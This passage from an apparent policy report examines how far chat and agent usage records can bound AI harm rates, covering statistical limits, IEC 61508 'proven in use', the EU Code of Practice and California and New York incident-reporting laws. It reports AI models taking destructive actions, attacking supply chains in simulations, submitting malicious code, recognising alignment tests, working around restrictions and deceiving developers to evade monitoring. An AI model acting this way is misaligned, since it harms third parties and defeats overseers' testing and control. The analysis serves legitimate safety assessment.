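| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Earlier tests had shown little of the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. According to *claude fable 5*, an online copy of Anthropic's safety documentation, the company rated the two models' behaviour as roughly comparable before release, but noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for users. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

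The result for GPT-6 Astra is the hardest to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often in pre-release tests than earlier OpenAI models. But in 89% of the runs, its reasoning correctly described the tool results as fabricated, so it might act differently with real tools.

### Good conduct without an opportunity

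Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attempted delivery in the simulations, so by the rule of three the upper limits on their rates of attempted delivery are about 0.6% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Opus 5.5. The limits should be somewhat higher because the runs repeated the same 100 exercises. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so it might attempt delivery in a setting where attacking is easier.

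A model in chat has almost no opportunity to do some kinds of damage, so nearly all of the chat volume is irrelevant, as it was for the rare requests about pathogens. Suppose 60 billion conversations included six real opportunities for one kind of damage, and the model did none. Its chance of doing the damage when given an opportunity might still be as high as 39%, because a model with that chance would do no damage in all six about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.39)^6 ≈ 0.05). If there were no opportunities, the record would set no limit on that chance.

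Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion. Suppose you think it equally likely that a model is safe everywhere or that it is safe in chat but causes serious harm in one agent task in 1,000. You would expect a clean chat record in either case, so a trillion harmless conversations should leave the probability of each at 50%. A thousand clean agent tasks would lower the probability that the model is unsafe as an agent to 27%, and 3,000 would lower it to about 5%.

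That calculation fails if a model acts differently when the stakes are high. It might handle thousands of small tasks well and still misbehave when given control of something important, so even a long record of agent work would be weak evidence about the cases that matter most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats this possibility, which it calls context-dependent misalignment, separately from misalignment that shows up everywhere, and acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

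UK AISI points out that alignment tests must establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, which is harder than establishing what it can do. Testers can't responsibly give a model control of a real power station, so they have to simulate the opportunity, and the model may recognise the simulation. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of the simulated exercises. It appeared much more often in the reasoning of newer Anthropic models, which also attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

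In the July incident, however, Mythos 5's reasoning tended to treat a real target as simulated, so the danger came from the model understating the stakes rather than waiting for high ones. Models can make this mistake outside tests too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models' reasoning mentioned being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use.

### What does carry over, and what agents have shown themselves

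A model's conduct in chat is some evidence of how it will act as an agent, because both depend on the same training and some of its effects carry over. In Gupta and colleagues' ordinary tool version, between 48% and 90% of the requests that a model had refused in chat did not lead to an unsafe action. A safety reminder in the system prompt cut Gemma 3's rate of unsafe actions on such requests from 25% to 3%, though Qwen's fell only from 63% to 39%.

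Agents have also behaved well in some tests that gave them a chance to do harm. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case.

A chat record is probably best used to raise prior confidence in an agent, rather than added to the agent's own exposure. In the earlier calculation for cars, raising prior confidence in the target from 50% to 90% cut the clean mileage needed to about a quarter. Good conduct in chat could reduce the number of clean tasks an agent needs by a similar share if it justified the same increase in confidence. To show that it does, a developer would need a record of how often well-behaved chatbots became well-behaved agents. Mythos 5's correct answers are a reason not to assume that behavior in the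 two settings matches closely.

For common harms, agent use can soon provide enough evidence without relying on chat records. A service that completed a million agent tasks a day would need three days without harm to show a harm rate below one in a million tasks, if it detected every harm. Tests suggest that agents are also improving. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online digest of Anthropic's findings, the failure rate on a test of destructive actions fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

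Greater autonomy can cancel out gains in alignment. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, but also said that people used it more autonomously than any earlier model and that it was better at working around restrictions. If errors per action halve while tasks take four times as many actions, the risk per task roughly doubles.

The agents' own record also contains the least evidence about the most dangerous actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 0.8% seemed irreversible and 27% seemed to have no human involved. If those two features were unrelated, only about 2,200 calls had both. Even if none of those calls caused serious harm, the ceiling on the rate of serious harm from unattended, irreversible actions would still be about one in 700. A developer could quickly lower that ceiling by counting such actions across all its traffic, but it would also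 have to check their consequences.

Supervised tasks can add to the evidence if developers record what the supervisors prevented. When a person stops an agent from deleting a database, the task is counted as harmless, even though the same agent working alone would have destroyed the data. Anthropic found that people most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Most of those surely prevented no real damage, but identifying the few that did would give an early estimate of what agents might do without supervision.

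## Do standards, laws and developers' risk reports accept a record of past use?

Engineers who build safety equipment for factories and power stations already have a formal way to argue from past use. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that opens a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. A component not assessed under the standard may still qualify if it is "proven in use", meaning its operating history shows it is reliable enough. The serious harms at issue range from single deaths to catastrophes, and each set of rules uses a different threshold.

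### What "proven in use" demands

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) lists the minimum evidence, including recorded hours of use, a formal system for collecting failures that separates dangerous ones from safe ones, records of every firmware revision, and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable to the old one. The company that will rely on the component must have this evidence, and it keeps overall responsibility even if a supplier does the assessment. A hospital relying on a chatbot in this way would need usage and failure records that only the developer has.

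The number of hours is the easiest requirement for a widely used chatbot to meet. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the rule of three to calculate how many hours are needed. For the strictest target in its table, fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, software must run for 300 million hours without a failure to give 95% confidence. The chatbot in the earlier example, with five billion user-hours in 60 days, would reach that total in under four days.

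Engineers dispute this route for software because it depends on many other conditions being true. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical client who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants the assessor to put that number into the formula. They answer that this generally won't work. One run of an operating system lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything the system receives in that time, including when each item arrives. The same sequence will almost never occur twice, so the client has no practical way to show that future inputs will follow the same distribution as past ones.

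They insist that the two distributions must be identical, because a very small difference can cause failures. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. This mode is usually missing from the maintainer's logs. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even if it has a long record without failures.

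Taken literally, this condition would rule out nearly every record of real use. It is too strict for modest claims, but "identical" is close to the right standard for the very low failure rates that make heavy use impressive. If a share δ of future use is of a kind absent from past use, the failure rate can rise by at most δ, even if every new use fails. A shift of one conversation in a million therefore hardly affects a claim that failures are rarer than one in 10,000. But it would raise a ceiling of one catastrophe in 20 billion conversations to about one in a million, 20,000 times higher.

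Hidden dependencies can also make a record of past use misleading. In one assessment, the developer of some moderately critical software said it didn't depend on GPS signals at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Years of use in places with good GPS reception would not have revealed the problem.

A popular chatbot meets few of these conditions:

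| Condition | Does a popular chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|
| Recorded use | Yes, in the developer's logs |
| A constant chance of failure | Not across updates, and OpenAI has introduced a new version number about every 52 days |
| Each run independent of earlier ones | Roughly, for a new chat, but not if the chatbot remembers old ones |
| Perfect detection of failures | No, for most kinds of serious harm |
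| The same inputs in future | No, because users and their requests keep changing |

Ladkin and Littlewood also require the software to be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but that alone doesn't rule them out, because an assessor can treat the random draw as part of the input. Agents are harder to assess this way because they can change the environment that later agents work in, as they did in UK AISI's July 2026 exercise.

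Ladkin and Littlewood say that even where the conditions hold, statistics alone rarely justify enough confidence, and assessors usually also need to know about the software's internal design. Assessors still have little such knowledge of large neural networks.

### The European Code's "safe reference model"

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

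In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, offer no equivalent of "proven in use". The nearest thing is a comparison with a "safe reference model". For a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons, a model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It came onto the market before the chapter's publication, or its provider has completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.
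- The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

None of these conditions sets a minimum amount of use. A model released the day before publication qualifies as easily as one that millions of people had used for two years. A company doesn't have to show that anyone had looked for harm from an older model, though the exemption for older models could be read as tacit acceptance of their clean record. Past use matters mainly as evidence against a model, because a serious incident could give reasonable grounds to reject it as a reference model.

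A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise and knows of no difference likely to increase the risk materially, and if the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The company may disregard minor gains in ability that don't add to the risk, but must leave a margin for its own uncertainty. In effect, it has to judge φ, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, without putting a number on it.

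Most flagship models will fail this test because developers build them to be more capable than their predecessors. Models that look alike before release can also behave very differently, as Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did in UK AISI's simulations.

In these comparisons, "model" means a single model version, and Samwald and colleagues note that versions can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A company therefore can't treat every version of ChatGPT since 2022 as one reference model. If it gives an approved chatbot access to a bank account, the result is a new version that it has to compare separately.

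The status mostly reduces outside scrutiny. The company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model, and it can skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office if the model qualifies for every risk it has identified. These exemptions are sensible for a smaller variant of a well-studied model, but they also remove some of the evidence that could show the company's judgement to be wrong.

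Samwald and colleagues treat heavy use itself as a possible source of danger. Their list of risk sources includes the number of people and businesses using a model.

### Monitoring and deadlines after release

Signatories must keep gathering information about a model's abilities, behaviour and effects as long as it is on the market. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults and log analysis that protects users' privacy. A company that runs its own chatbot must monitor the model as part of that product.

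The company must update its report if a material change in a model's tools or use undermines the case for accepting its risks. The same applies to a serious incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model. When the company itself makes the change, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing it, but it may reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that still apply and whose reasoning remains sound.

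The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 |

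Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The deadlines speed up the reporting of harms that someone has already traced to the model, but don't help with a death that nobody connects with a chatbot. Signatories must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, but these sources miss many harms for the reasons given earlier.

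When reporting a serious incident under the EU AI Act, companies must name the model, describe the harm and give the chain of events. The European Commission published the official form on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The required information listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doesn't include how much people had used the model. Companies may also combine several similar incidents in one report, so there can be fewer reports than incidents.

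The main change in 2026 was in enforcement. Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that a separate law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the postponement did not affect enforcement from August 2026 for general-purpose models.

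### What California and New York count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) obliges frontier developers, meaning those who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law counts four kinds of incident:

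- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights
- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single event
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

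A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would normally fall outside all four kinds, but a single death is enough under the European deadlines. The malicious code that Mythos 5 submitted to a real software project probably falls outside them too, because the maintainer refused it and no harm followed. The fourth kind does cover some near misses, so a total of all four wouldn't be a count of harms.

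New York has amended its law to match. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended law uses the same definition but allows only 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. The firm warns that the federal government may try to override both laws.

California's reporting form must include fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same items for New York. Neither state requires the model version or a figure for exposure.

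Little of this will reach the public. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), describes a confidential portal where developers file their reports. California exempts these reports from its public records law, but Cal OES must produce an anonymised summary each year. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's first is due a year later.

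Suppose one of these summaries covered a full year and listed no incidents. Readers couldn't calculate a rate per conversation, because nobody would have reported the number of conversations. If use was steady, they could still put a ceiling on the yearly total without that number. The ceiling would be three incidents a year across all the developers covered if every incident was discovered and reported, or six if only half were. But an anonymised total couldn't show whether one company's model accounted for most of that risk.

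### How much weight do developers give their own records?

In its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses past conversations to simulate the new model, but its forecast does not depend on whether the old model's replies were harmless. OpenAI's caution about an absence of observed failures in the GPT-6 Astra card is another reason not to give a clean record much weight.

Anthropic has come closer to citing field experience directly, with its search of past records for break-ins and its September finding of almost no misuse of its strongest models. As explained earlier, neither by itself supports the claim that the harm rate is low. Anthropic's 2026 risk report also acknowledges that a model could be misaligned only in particular contexts, and months of ordinary use might never include them.

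### What an outsider would need

To calculate an upper bound, an outsider needs the exposure n, the number of harms and the detection probability s. With no known harms, the bound is 3/(n × s), and it applies only to the version and setting that produced n. Current rules require some of the necessary information:

| Disclosure | European Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure by version and setting | A description of versions and uses, without counts | Not required |
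| Definition of harm | Yes, including a single death | Yes, mostly for much rarer events |
| Harms that occurred | Reports to regulators | Reports to the state, with anonymised yearly summaries |
| Detection probability | Not required | Not required |
| Near misses | Patterns linked to a serious incident | Only some cases of deception by a model |

The missing figures can greatly change the answer. Suppose a developer reported that one version of an agent had completed 200 million tasks with no known serious harm, and an independent audit had shown that s was at least 20%. The ceiling would be one serious harm in about 13 million tasks. If the developer also disclosed that only two million of those tasks involved unsupervised, irreversible actions, the ceiling for those tasks would be one in about 133,000. Without the audit, an outsider couldn't calculate either figure.

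Near misses, such as destructive actions that supervisors stopped, would be useful evidence because they are more common than disasters. A rule that requires reports of them only after a serious incident loses most of this evidence.

The AI Office could already ask companies for exposure counts and evidence about detection, although the answers might not become public. Adding this information to the routine reports would require revising the Code. The experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. A two-year schedule would put the first review in mid-2027.
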